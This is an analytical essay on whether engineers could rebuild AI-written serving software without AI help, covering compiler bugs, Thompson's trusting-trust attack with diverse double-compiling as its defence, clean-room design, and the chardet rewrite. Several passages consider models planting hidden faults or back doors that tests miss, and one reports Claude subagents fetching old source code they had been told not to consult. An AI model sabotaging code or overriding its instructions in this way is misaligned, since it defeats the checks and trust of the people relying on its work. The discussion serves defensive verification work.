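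Some faults would be hard to notice. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Jones reports that the compiler contains code to avoid computing the same expression twice, but that this optimisation didn't happen in the few programs tested. Jones remarks that discovering this takes a very different skill from writing the optimisation. harshanu.space also found that the compiled programs lacked function names and usable stack traces, the lists of calls that led to a crash, so if the team's server crashed, a debugger could hardly show where.

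A competent team could probably repair a sign error once somebody had reduced it to a short program. It could probably also fix the first bug that users reported, in which the compiler failed on the README's own example because it couldn't find two standard files. Making the compiled code run faster would be much harder. Carlini tried to remove several of the compiler's limitations with the model's help and only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking existing features.

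A company can measure this directly. The organiser could put one of Regehr's 11 bugs back into the compiler, give an engineer the short program that exposes it, and time her work with the AI models turned off.

A team with a second compiler may be able to avoid the repair by compiling the troublesome file with GCC, as Carlini's agents did. But the organiser should check that the `gcc` command actually runs GCC, because *rust-gcc*, a personal project, repackages Claude's compiler under the command names `gcc` and `cc`. On a machine set up that way, the team would be retrying the file with the same compiler that had just failed.

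### Faults in tools that nobody has read

Sceptics may say that a company shouldn't depend on a compiler that nobody has read, because it might contain serious mistakes or something that a model hid on purpose. Mistakes are the weaker half of this objection, since human-written compilers also contain them and few engineers have read the ones they use. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs over three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes similar faults in ptxas, the NVIDIA program that turns PTX into GPU instructions. A search found 40 wrongly compiled programs in three days and about 80 a week later, though some of them probably share a cause.

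Claude's compiler is still worse than GCC in this respect. Regehr says that random testing of production compilers mostly finds bugs in their optimisers, whereas these 11 were mainly basic misreadings of C. A newer model would presumably make fewer such mistakes. The invented team also has some protection against ordinary mistakes, because it compares its server's answers with recorded ones.

Hidden behaviour is a harder problem, because whoever hides it can make sure that the tests don't trigger it. Reading the source code may not reveal it either, as Ken Thompson's tampered compiler showed. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, retells the steps of the attack:

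1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret way in.
2. The attacker changes it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both changes.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the result, and puts the original source back.

Thompson tried this on a group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. He had also altered the disassembler, a tool for inspecting executable files, to conceal the change. His argument applies to every program that handles code between the source file and the processor, including assemblers and loaders. If any of them might have been altered, reading the source can't guarantee what the machine will do.

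If nobody reads a compiler's source, a model could sabotage the compiler by leaving a fault there, without needing Thompson's trick. Claude's compiler also couldn't pass an alteration on to new copies of itself in the way Thompson described, because it is written in Rust and compiles only C. Anyone with a trustworthy Rust compiler can build a fresh copy from source, which took 17.5 seconds on Jones's computer. Thompson's trick remains a danger if an AI-written compiler compiles its own source or if a model has altered the Rust compiler.

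### Diverse double-compiling

Bootstrapping guards against Thompson's attack by replacing the compiler. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, checks the one that is already there. Call the installed compiler A, its published source *s*, and a second, unrelated compiler T. The check has four steps:

1. Compile *s* with A, and confirm that the result is identical to A. If it isn't, something uncontrolled, such as a time stamp, is affecting the build and needs fixing first.
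2. Compile *s* with T, and call the result B. Its bytes will normally differ from A's, because T chooses different instructions, but it should behave as *s* describes.
3. Compile *s* with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, byte by byte.

The test is whether c(*s*, c(*s*, T)) = A, where c(*s*, X) is the result of compiling *s* with compiler X. If A is a faithful build of *s*, then A and B are two builds of the same program, so they must produce the same output when they compile the same source. Step 1 showed that A produces A when it compiles *s*, so B must too. If A contains a hidden alteration, A adds it to its copy in step 1, but A isn't used in steps 2 and 3, so C lacks the alteration and doesn't match A.

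Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), extends the method to compilers built by a different compiler. T first compiles the source of that parent compiler, and the result then compiles *s*. Checking Claude's compiler would require this extended method, with the usual Rust compiler as the parent and an independent Rust compiler as T.

The method rests on four assumptions:

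- T, the machine and the comparison program contain nothing that would affect this particular check. T may be slow, and it may even be malicious in ways that don't touch *s*.
- T gives the same meaning as A to every language feature that *s* uses.
- The compiler options and other inputs that affect the output are the same in steps 1 and 3.
- The compiler that *s* describes is deterministic.

Wheeler recommends choosing a T that is much older than A and shares no ancestry with it, because nobody is likely to have planted a trigger for a compiler that didn't exist yet. The archived compilers from the strict version would be good candidates if they can compile *s*. Two compilers written by the same model would be a poor pair, since a fault in the model could have put the same trigger in both.

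In Wheeler's first trial, on the small compiler TinyCC with GCC as T, the files didn't match. He traced the difference to two innocent causes. TinyCC mishandled the sign of certain 8-bit numbers, and it saved two bytes of leftover memory with some constants. Once he worked around both, the files were identical. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove sabotage.

A match shows that A corresponds to *s*, so a reader of the source could find everything that is in the executable. It doesn't show that *s* is sound or that anyone understands it. If a model put a back door in the source, every honest build will include it, and the check will pass. If a compiler has 100,000 unread lines, a match establishes only that those are the lines that run, which makes them worth reading but doesn't replace reading them.

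That reader must also follow changes between versions. Wheeler describes an attack in which malicious code appears in the source of one release, alters the compiler that builds the next, and then disappears from the source. The repository of Claude's compiler has 3,982 commits, so agents can produce far more versions than a small team could read. Running the check on every release would catch an alteration that survived only in the executable.

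### What a proof would change

With formal verification, people may not have to read the whole compiler. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C. Its developers wrote most of it in the language of Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that the assembly code it generates means the same as the source program. If a model wrote both a compiler and such a proof, Coq would check the proof as it would a human-written one. A sceptic could skip reading the compiler and concentrate on the statement the proof establishes, which should be much shorter.

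A proof that the compiler translates C correctly would answer most of the worry about hidden behaviour. But the statement being proved could still describe C wrongly, and the proof may not cover the assembler and linker. Somebody also has to turn the proven source into an executable, which makes Thompson's attack possible again, though double-compiling can help there. Wheeler notes that a proven compiler may lack many optimisations, because they are difficult to prove correct, but says it would make an excellent T, the trusted compiler in double-compiling, for checking a faster one.

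A proof wouldn't make the compiler easier to repair or extend. If the company bought a new kind of processor, the team would have to change the compiler and then the proof. Few engineers can write proofs of this kind, so with the models off, the company might be unable to change the compiler even though it could trust it.

### When the agent is the compiler

The tool-permitted version assumes that AI models leave behind tools that people can use without them, but an agent can also do a tool's work itself. In *EdgeALM*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a processor for language models that understand and produce speech. They built it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and gave it a new instruction set. Such a processor would normally need its own compiler, library and serving engine. Yang and colleagues instead gave an agent the instruction set, the circuit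 design and the speech models, and had it write the finished software for each model directly.

The agent wrote a candidate program, compared its output with the original model's, ran it on the chip, and used any failure to revise it. For one speech model, the agent had working software after 36 minutes, which ran at 1.79 tokens a second. After 19.5 hours and 127 versions, it reached 12.52 tokens a second, just above the target of 12.5 that people had set. It kept notes on what had worked and what had failed, to use in later attempts. Yang and colleagues have run more than 20 models on the chip.

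If every model were switched off, the finished programs would still run, but the company would have no compiler to make new ones. The tool-permitted version would give little help to a team that had to rebuild the software for one speech model. The team couldn't use the agent's notes, because they are AI-written documents. The second condition excludes the stored program for that speech model, because it is the thing to be rebuilt, and the programs for the other models, because they do many of the same jobs. The team would be left with the driver, the chip maker's own design tools and, if people wrote it, a description of the instruction set.

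It would then have to write the chip's instructions by hand or build the missing compiler first. Writing them by hand might be bearable, because one instruction can do all the repeated reading, multiplying and storing for a whole block of a matrix. Yang and colleagues believe these large steps made the chip easier for the agent to program, and the same might be true for people.

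## The documentation-permitted version: AI-written documents allowed, AI-written code excluded

Under the documentation-permitted version, the team may use any explanations AI models wrote before the test, including design documents, comments, commit messages and runbooks (step-by-step instructions for operating a system and recovering it after a fault). The team must write the code itself, using tools that no model produced and without live AI help. For example, engineers who had to program the speech chip by hand could read the agent's notes but couldn't run anything it had written.

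This version suits a company that has to discard its AI-written code but can still use the documents. For example, the company might have found that an agent tampered with some files. A tampered kernel does damage even if nobody reads it, but a false sentence in a design document does none until an engineer acts on it, and she may notice the error first. A company might also want to own its server code. According to the law firm Reed Smith, AI-generated code is not copyrightable, so the company might have people write a new server. But a company that suspects its models of lying should use the strict version, because an engineer could follow a document with a planted design fault and unknowingly build that fault into the server.

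The organiser prepares the machines as in the strict version and then adds the documents, which may not match the machines' software. For example, a recent design document may depend on 4-bit matrix multiplication, which the team's 2022 toolkit doesn't have.

### Getting the code out of the documents

AI-written comments usually sit in files full of AI-written code, so the organiser has to extract them before the test:

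1. A program that can parse the language splits each AI-written file into code and comments.
2. The program copies the comments into a new file, with the name of the source file and function each one came from.
3. Someone outside the team deletes any code inside the comments, such as old lines that a model disabled instead of removing, or examples of how to call a function.
4. The team receives the new file and never sees the original.

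In human-written files, AI-written comments can stay where they are, because the team may read the code around them.

Extracting comments from the code makes many of them less useful. Suppose the line `blocks = (tokens + 15) // 16` had the comment "Round up, or the last few tokens have nowhere to go." An engineer who sees only the comment knows that she has to round something up, but not that a block holds 16 tokens. A comment such as "This looks wrong but isn't" is useless without its line.

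Design documents often contain code. If the organiser excluded source files but left code listings in documents, a model could have put the whole server in an appendix, and the team could type it in along with anything hidden in it. The organiser should cut the listings and keep the prose. A sentence like "Divide the number of tokens by 16 and round up" can stay, even though it gives an engineer as much information as the line of Python does, because she still has to write the line herself and can get it wrong.

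Pseudocode, which describes a program's steps in a mixture of code and English, falls between documentation and code. It should be excluded if someone who didn't understand the server could convert it to code line by line. The documents can keep names and numbers that are set outside the server, such as the layout of the weights file or the fields in a user's request, since any working server would need the same ones. In a runbook, a person can replace each AI-written command with a description of what it does.

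### What clean-room design was for

Software companies have long used clean-room design to build programs from documents without showing the builders the original code. As Reed Smith describes it, one team studies an existing program and writes a specification of what it does, with no code in it. Another team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the specification alone. The company keeps records throughout so it can later prove the separation. The best-known case is Compaq's copy of the IBM BIOS, the built-in software that starts a PC. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) dates the copy to 1982.

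The procedure exists because copyright protects how a program's code is written, but not what the program does. A company accused of copying can use its records to show that the people who wrote the new code had no access to the old code. The procedure was never meant to show that those people were clever or could have written the new code without the specification. Reed Smith adds that it doesn't protect a company against patent or trade secret claims.

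A rebuild test can borrow the barrier and the records, but several other things change.

| | Clean-room design | Documentation-permitted version |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the documents | People who studied the old code | AI models, perhaps the ones that wrote the code |
| What the builders may not receive | The old program's code | AI-produced code and tools, and live assistance |
| Whether builders may know the old code | No | Yes, if the company records who does |
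| Whether builders can get an unclear passage explained | Yes, if the teams record the exchange | No, because the models are off |
| What a finished program is evidence for | The builders did not copy the code | People can build the program from these documents |

The biggest difference is that copyright law lets the builders take every idea in the specification, while a company running a rebuild test may have hoped its engineers could supply those ideas themselves. Under copyright law, a more detailed specification therefore does no harm as long as it leaves out the code.

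The rule about prior knowledge is also looser, because the engineers who maintain a server are the ones who would rebuild it in an emergency. But if those engineers do the rebuild, the company can't claim that the documents alone were enough, as a dispute in 2026 illustrates.

### The chardet dispute

chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a piece of text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard, its maintainer since 2012, wanted looser terms, partly so that the library could join Python's standard library. On 2 March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, which chardet's *Changelog* (2026) calls a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite". Claude had written it to his specifications in five days.

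Two days later Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. Willison quotes Pilgrim's argument that a complete rewrite made no difference because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". Blanchard replied that a clean room requires a strict separation between those who know the old program and those who write the new one, and that this separation "did not exist here". But he argued that the procedure is only a way to ensure that the new code isn't derived from the old, and that he could show this by comparing the two.

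In the chardet rewrite, the person who wrote the specification and the model that wrote the code had both been exposed to the original library. Blanchard explains in *chardet rewrite controversy* that he had known the old implementation for over a decade and used Claude partly to keep his own habits out of the new one. But Claude's training data included chardet. When he asked Claude to describe the library without looking anything up, it reproduced much of the design, including how the library traces a text byte by byte.

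Claude also read some of the old code during the work. In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard wrote that he had started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree". He later went through the transcripts and published a log that is less tidy:

- On the first day, one of Claude's subagents (helper agents that it starts for parts of a job) tried to search his copy of the old repository, and he refused permission.
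- He told Claude to use three old files, almost entirely his own work, for facts such as which languages use which encodings.
- He asked it to compare the new version's speed with the old ones, and it read a file from each of two old releases to see how to call them.
- Two days after Claude had finished the detection engine, its subagents fetched all 567 lines of a central file, `universaldetector.py`, from GitHub. He hadn't asked for this. They wanted to check how some old settings behaved.

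His instructions told Claude not to look at the existing code but didn't prevent it from doing so. His first account of the separation was wrong, though he gave it in good faith. A company running a rebuild test should therefore block access to excluded code and log what the team opens, rather than rely on instructions and memory.

Blanchard gives impressive evidence that the finished code differs from the previous version. JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and formatting, compared versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 as wholes and found 0.04% similarity on its average measure and 1.3% on its maximum measure. The only three matches were import statements, routine set-up for a command-line program, and a coincidence between two lists. By comparison, most earlier releases shared over 80% with the one before. Another tool, Copydetect, compared the two versions file by file. The highest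 similarity was 59%, for a three-line file that starts the program and looks much the same in any Python package, and the next highest was 25%. The design also changed from dozens of detectors running in parallel to a sequence of 12 stages.

Low similarity doesn't prove independence. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a model can easily rewrite a program in a different style. A translation of chardet into Lisp would look very different from the original, but most people would still call it derived. The machine translation of Bun from Zig to Rust is a real example.

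People still disagree about the licence. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, said in a comment quoted by Willison that he saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use the LGPL. The blog post *You never actually own a project* sides with Pilgrim. Blanchard notes that no court has ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite. The library has kept its old name but now has an even looser licence, and chardet's *Changelog* marks the changes Blanchard made with Claude.

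Blanchard's best argument is about the output, and a company running a rebuild test can't use it. If a new program contains nothing protected from the old one, what its author had read may not matter under copyright law. But a rebuild test is about what people can do with limited help, and the company can't tell from the finished server how much help they had. An engineer who had memorised the AI-written server could write it out in her own style and get a similarity score near zero.

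The company can borrow his memory exercise instead. Before the test, each engineer writes down everything she remembers about the old server, and someone outside the team compares her notes with the server's code. She can still take part whatever she remembers, and the company can then say how much of the design the team already knew.

Other claims of clean-room work come with less evidence. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) discusses ArtCraft, a set of free programs that imitate seven of Adobe's. Its developer reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 and describes the programs as clean-room versions, built from public specifications and observation. Guadamuz notes that nobody outside the project yet knows how much of the code Claude generated. Outsiders can judge the chardet rewrite much better because its maintainer published the transcripts, including the unflattering parts.

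### A document that contains code and mistakes

Blanchard's *chardet architecture regurgitation* reproduces in full Claude's description of the library, a good example of a document that an organiser would have to edit. The description includes a short Python program and tables of what the detector should do after each kind of byte. A programmer could turn those tables into part of the detector almost mechanically, so the organiser should remove them.

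They are also unreliable. One pair of tables, for the Chinese encoding GB2312, puts the space in the same class as control characters and treats that whole class as an error. A programmer who followed the tables exactly would produce a detector that rules out GB2312 for any text containing a space. Claude labelled the byte classes "conceptual", but the table of results has no such warning. Blanchard was able to find other errors because he had the source code to check the description against. Claude had left out several components, got a formula wrong, and invented names such as `ME_TWO` for states that have only numbers in the source.

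### The stored-answers argument

A more basic objection to this version is that a good enough document does the same job as a chatbot. It goes like this:

1. A rebuild test bans live assistance because a model supplies answers that the engineers would otherwise have to work out.
2. A thorough enough AI-written document supplies the same answers.
3. If a test bans one source because it supplies these answers, it should ban any other AI source that supplies them.
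4. The test should therefore ban thorough AI-written documents too.

Suppose an engineer wants to know when the server may reuse the memory of a cancelled request. She could ask a model and be told to wait until the GPU has finished its current step, or she could find the same sentence in a design document the model wrote last year. It's hard to see why she has worked out the answer herself in the second case but not the first.

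One reply is that an engineer can't ask a document about a new fault. If the new server crashes whenever two long requests arrive together, she could paste the error into a chatbot and get a diagnosis of her own code. The design document can't contain that diagnosis, because her code didn't exist when the model wrote the document. The company could have had a model write up 10,000 possible faults in advance, which would make the document more like the chatbot. But she would still have to understand her crash well enough to find the right entry, and the list might not include her mistake. The reply defeats premise 2 for questions about the team's new code, but not for questions about the old server's design, which a document can answer completely.

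Another reply, against premise 1, is that a document survives an outage. If the test simulates an outage, it bans live assistance because the models would be unavailable, not because they supply answers. The documents would still be on the company's disks, so removing them would make the test harsher than the emergency. This seems right for an outage, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know what its engineers understand. That test bans models because they supply answers, and a document that explains the design is as much a substitute for understanding as a model is. The argument therefore succeeds against using this version to test design knowledge, but fails against using it to rehearse a loss of models or code.

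Premise 3 covers only AI-written answers, so the argument doesn't rule out human-written manuals, which also supply answers but which nobody wants to ban. There must then be a reason to treat AI-written answers differently. A company has one if it wants to know how much its engineers depend on AI. If it only wants to know what they can remember without looking anything up, it has no such reason and should take away the human-written design documents too.

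Even in a rehearsal for an outage, the rule against material prepared for the test should cover documents as well as code.

### How much of the work the documents have done

A document's thoroughness is a matter of degree, so the company should measure it. The measure is coverage, *A*/*Q*, where *Q* is the number of questions the team had to settle to build the server and *A* is the number that the AI-written documents answered correctly.

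*Q* is best counted by someone outside the team, who lists the decisions in the finished server and adds the faults that the team had to diagnose. The same person then checks which of these the documents covered. If engineers instead log questions only when they get stuck, they will miss everything they learned by reading the design document at the start, and the coverage will look too low.

Questions also differ in difficulty. The last column of this invented result is the estimated time an engineer would need to answer each question without the documents.

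| Kind of question | Questions | Answered correctly by AI-written documents | Hours per question without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and file formats | 100 | 90 | 0.5 |
| How the old design works | 60 | 36 | 3 |
| Faults in the new code | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 128 | |

The documents cover 128 of the 200 questions, or 64%. Answering all 200 without the documents would take 470 hours, and the 128 account for 165 of those hours, so coverage weighted by hours is only about 35%. If the answers to 40 of the 128 are also in human-written manuals, the team depended on AI-written documents for 88 questions, or 44% of the 200. The company should report the weighted figure alongside the unweighted one, because a model can easily raise the unweighted figure by documenting hundreds of trivial settings.

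Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea to score documentation before anyone relies on it. In *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, they turned each of 4,170 past changes from 12 open-source projects into questions a developer might ask about whether the software already has a feature, which files implement it, and what details are missing from a description of it. A language model then tried to answer from the AI-generated documentation, and its score became the documentation's score. Documentation from the best method improved the rate at which an AI agent solved reported issues by 20%, but the source code still added information that the documentation lacked, especially about whether a feature existed and where.

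A company could do the same with past changes to its server to get an early estimate of coverage. The estimate would probably be too high for the harder parts of a rebuild, because the questions come from changes to a working program. Wang and colleagues also used language models in place of developers, and a model may find an answer in a long document that a tired engineer would miss.

### Which search tools count as live assistance

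A company may have thousands of pages of AI-written documents, so the team needs a way to search them. Some search tools run an AI model on every query. The rule's test is whether a model produces anything in response to the engineer's query.

| Tool | What happens when an engineer searches | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that writes answers | A model reads the results and composes a reply | Live assistance |
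| Semantic search | A learned model converts the query into numbers and finds passages with similar numbers | Live assistance, though it writes nothing |
| Plain index of AI-written pages | An ordinary program looks up the words in a list | The pages are AI-written documents, and the program is a tool |
| Printed manual | She looks in the index at the back | A document, AI-written or human-written |

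Semantic search is the only difficult case. The engineer sees only existing pages, but finding the right page can be most of the help. Suppose she types "memory fills up after users hang up" and the tool takes her to a page about cancelled requests that contains none of those words. The model has connected her symptom with its cause, which is a small diagnosis. The definition of live assistance also covers any output that a model produces in response to the team, including a search ranking. The organiser should turn semantic search off, and report it as an exception if the team can't work without it.

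Blocking the AI summary on a web search page isn't enough, because large search engines also use learned models to rank the links below it. But a list of related pages that a model compiled before the test counts as an AI-written document, because the model didn't produce it in response to anyone's query.

With a plain index, the author of the search program matters as well as the author of the pages. The documentation-permitted version allows a human-written program that searches AI-written pages, but not an AI-written program that searches human-written pages. The tool-permitted version allows the second but not the first. All four versions allow a printed manual written by a human, and the documentation-permitted and models-off versions also allow one written by a model.

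### How accurate AI-written documentation is

AI-written documentation looks good and often is. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025), which covers 31 papers, concludes that it can match or beat human-written documentation despite occasional inaccuracies. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) examines 46 cases in which open-source developers said they had used ChatGPT for documentation and judges about 90% of them successful. In one case, a contributor added an explanation of a text-matching pattern because the pattern was hard to read. In another, a contributor who didn't know the right installation commands had ChatGPT supply them, and the study uses this case to warn that ChatGPT can be confidently wrong. The developers chose to submit all of these texts, so they had presumably discarded some worse ones.

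Stricter checks give worse results. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites work by Kang and colleagues, who found inaccurate statements in about a fifth of the comments that early frontier models generated. The usual automatic scores didn't detect them. The review adds that documents are generally harder for a model to check than code, because it can't run them to see whether they work.

How accurate a document seems also depends on how much detail the judge requires. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) tested how well language models could explain the relationship between passages of documentation and particular code. Over 97% of the explanations got the basic relationship right. When explanations had to be complete and precise, most of the models' scores fell below 58%, and the best score on either of the two projects was 71.1%. A manager who wants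 an overview could use nearly all of the explanations, but a team rebuilding the code needs complete and precise ones.

These figures come largely from older models, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. But recent agents still have trouble keeping documents up to date. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 292 tasks from open-source projects such as Helm and PostHog. Each agent received the project's files and a reason to look at the documentation, such as a change to the code. It had to decide whether the documentation needed an update and, if so, write one that an experienced technical writer would accept. In 33.1% of the failures, the agent missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In another 30.1%, it corrected the first relevant page it found but left other pages out of date. Some of the researchers work for companies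 that sell documentation tools, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but outdated pages are a familiar fault in human-written documentation too.

The ban on seeing the AI-written code applies only to the team, so an organiser can catch some errors before the test by comparing the documents with that code. *DocAgent* (2025) proposes a simple check called the existence ratio, which is the share of the functions, classes and other code elements named in a document that actually exist. Claude's invented `ME_TWO` would lower the ratio, but the misplaced space in the GB2312 table would not, because that error does not involve a name.

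### How well people work from it

Correct information helps people understand code. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) reports an experiment in which 56 people worked through four exercises on an unfamiliar program. One group saw labels naming the standard algorithms in the code, which are often hard to spot, and the other group did not. The labels improved comprehension by about 23% and had no effect on the time people took. The labels were accurate, so the result shows what good documentation can add, whether a person or an AI writes it.

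Incomplete comments are less helpful than they seem. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged whether AI-written postconditions, which state what must be true after a function has run, were correct. Some postconditions came with a comment that matched them exactly, some with a wrong, incomplete or overly detailed comment, and some with no comment.

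People who saw an incomplete comment were right 54.3% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw an exact one. They were also right less often than people who saw no comment (62.7%), though the researchers call that difference anecdotal. People with an incomplete comment took about 19% longer than people with none, and were significantly more confident. An engineer who relies on an incomplete comment during a rebuild could therefore spend longer on a question, get it wrong, and be more confident in her answer.

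Older work supports the same conclusion. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) cites a finding by Börstler and Paech that comments make code seem more readable whatever their quality. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson in which some names in real code misled readers so badly that meaningless single letters would have been better. Function names that an organiser attaches to extracted comments could mislead readers in the same way.

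*Reversa* (2026) cites Macke and Doyle, who also found that incorrect documentation harmed language models' understanding of code, while missing documentation did not necessarily do so. None of these experiments tested whether people could rebuild a program from documents without its code, so they can only suggest what would happen if people tried.

### When a wrong document is worse than none

An engineer who doubts a document can normally check it against the code. In this version she often can't, because the organiser has removed the AI-written code, and she can't ask the model to explain the document either.

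Suppose she reads in the design document that the server may reuse a cancelled request's memory immediately, when the old server waited for the GPU to finish. She follows the document. The new server passes its early tests, but under heavy load it occasionally gives one user part of another's answer. Because the document describes her design as correct, she spends days looking for the fault elsewhere. Without the document, she would have had to think about when the memory was free, and might well have chosen to wait.

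A simple calculation shows when this risk outweighs the benefit. Let *w* be the time she needs to work out an answer herself, *r* the time to look it up, *p* the chance that the document is wrong, and *d* the time she loses before she discovers that. Looking it up takes *r* hours if the document is right and *r* + *d* + *w* if it is wrong, because she then has to work out the answer anyway. The average is *r* + *p*(*d* + *w*). This is less than *w* only if

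*p* < (*w* − *r*) / (*w* + *d*).

If *w* is three hours, *r* is 15 minutes and *d* is ten hours (all invented values), the document saves time as long as it is wrong less than about 21% of the time. If a mistake adds 30 hours, as one in memory management easily could, the limit falls to about 8%.

The team can do much better by testing a claim before building on it. The table assumes that one answer in five is wrong, roughly the rate Kang and colleagues found for comments. In the last row, she spends half an hour on an experiment that always exposes a wrong answer, such as cancelling requests while the GPU is busy.

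| Invented case | Average hours per question |
|---|---|
| No document | 3 |
| Untested document, each mistake costs 10 hours | 2.85 |
| Untested document, each mistake costs 30 hours | 6.85 |
| Document tested first | 1.35 |

Experiments will miss some mistakes, and many settings aren't worth half an hour of testing each. The team should save its testing for claims about memory, timing and anything else that could fail long after the early tests pass.

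## Keeping AI models out during the test

All four versions of the rebuild test ban live AI assistance, and the ban has to last for the whole rebuild, which could take three months. Nobody has published an account of enforcing such a ban during a software rebuild. Researchers enforce similar bans when they measure how much AI helps people, because they need a control group that works without AI.

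### The control arm of a biology trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 of the beginners to a control arm, which could use the internet but not language models.

The control arm worked apart from the people who had AI, on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. The researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI companies' websites and the AI summaries in search results. They did this on the devices and again on the network, so a participant who got past one block would still have met the other. They also restricted contact with people:

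| Resource | What the control arm could do |
|---|---|
| Search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, research databases, online textbooks | Use them freely |
| Question-and-answer sites, forums, social media | Read them, but not post, comment or vote |
| Chat rooms, messaging apps, email | Nothing |
| AI tools, including search summaries | Nothing |

Under the read-only rule, a participant could read old answers on a forum but couldn't ask a new question, because a stranger who replied might have pasted in a chatbot's answer.

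Monitoring software recorded which applications and websites participants used and for how long. Participants also agreed not to study the tasks between sessions, and the control arm agreed not to use language models for help. The researchers' blocks didn't cover participants' own phones at home, so compliance depended largely on their honesty.

In a survey taken when they finished or left the study, 65 of the 76 said they had never used an AI tool during it. Two said they had used one once, and two said they had done so occasionally, meaning in no more than a quarter of sessions. The other seven didn't answer. So 4 of the 69 who answered, or about 6%, admitted using AI. If the other seven had also used it, the rate would be 11 of 76, or 14%. Some people may have used AI without admitting it. Hong and colleagues found that leaving out the four who admitted it changed none of their conclusions.

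This is a good record for eight weeks, but a rebuild team would be harder to police because its members are software engineers, who know far more ways around a firewall than biology beginners. Before the test, the organiser should have an engineer from outside the team spend a day trying to reach a model from the test machines. The engineer should check the code editor as well as the browser, since many editors have AI completion built in, and look for small models stored on the disks.

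### What "no AI" leaves in place

The blocks stopped the control arm from querying a model, but not from reading web pages that a model had written. This kind of blocking would therefore suit only the models-off version of a rebuild test. The other three versions need a prepared library instead of the live web. Teams in the strict and tool-permitted versions may not read AI-written pages. A team in the documentation-permitted version may read them, but may not use the AI-written code that a live website would also show. Even in the models-off version, the organiser would have to report an ordinary search engine as an exception, because its learned ranking counts as live assistance.

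Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) drew a similar line for much shorter tasks. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, 59 computing students had half an hour for three small C programs. The no-AI group had Google with its AI features disabled. The researchers blocked the major AI sites and told the students not to look for others. They accepted that this was not the Google students normally use, because they wanted a clear difference between searching and talking to a chatbot.

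Students could also get some human help. If a student made no progress for ten minutes, a researcher could clarify the task or suggest a concept or direction, but could not give any code. Researchers stepped in four times. In a rebuild test, a hint like "think about when that memory becomes free" could save days, so the organiser should either give no hints or record every one.

An organiser could also define "no AI" by date, as in the strict version, and provide only web pages saved before a chosen year.

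People who run these studies agree that there is no standard control group. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 of them. Some studies limit the control group to web search or other tools without AI, while others give it human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub's Copilot, so Copilot's measured benefit depends on which older tools the control group kept. The paper concludes that the right control depends on the research question. Similarly, the right exclusions in a rebuild test depend on the reference situation.

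The comparison also shifts over time as companies build AI into everyday tools. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which small changes to the reference point add up to a large change that nobody notices. If a company repeats the tool-permitted version every year with that year's tools, the team could pass every time while the tools do a little more of the work and the engineers a little less. To detect this, the company could also give each team a short exercise that always uses the same task and permitted tools, such as writing one kernel in a day.

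An organiser who uses AI models to run the test can end up giving the team AI help. *AppSci-Bench*, by Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), tests how well AI models build software agents for businesses. A language model plays the customer, who starts with a vague request and gives details only when asked, and language models do part of the scoring. In a rebuild test, somebody has to answer the team's questions about what the server should do. This should be a person, because a simulated customer would be giving live assistance. An automatic grader would be too if the team saw its comments, so any grades from a model should wait until the test is over.

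### The rebuilt server is an AI model too

The invented team has a more awkward problem, because it is trying to get a language model running. Once the new server produces sensible text, the engineers have a model that may be able to answer questions about GPU programming. This could happen early, since engineers usually get a server working correctly before they make it fast. An engineer could then ask the model how to speed up the server's attention kernel. A firewall wouldn't stop her, because the model is already on her machine.

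The team can't test a server without running the model, so the ban on live assistance needs an exception. The simplest one lets the team run the model only on the agreed prompts. The organiser logs every input to the server, and an engineer who types in her own question has broken the rules.

A safer method is to give the team stand-in weights, which are random numbers stored in files with the same layout as the real ones:

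1. Before the test, the organiser runs the old server on the stand-in weights and records the probabilities it calculates for each next token.
2. The team builds and tests its server with the same stand-in weights. The arithmetic is the same, so the probabilities should match apart from small rounding differences, but any text that comes out is gibberish.
3. The organiser loads the real weights only to check the finished server against the recorded answers.

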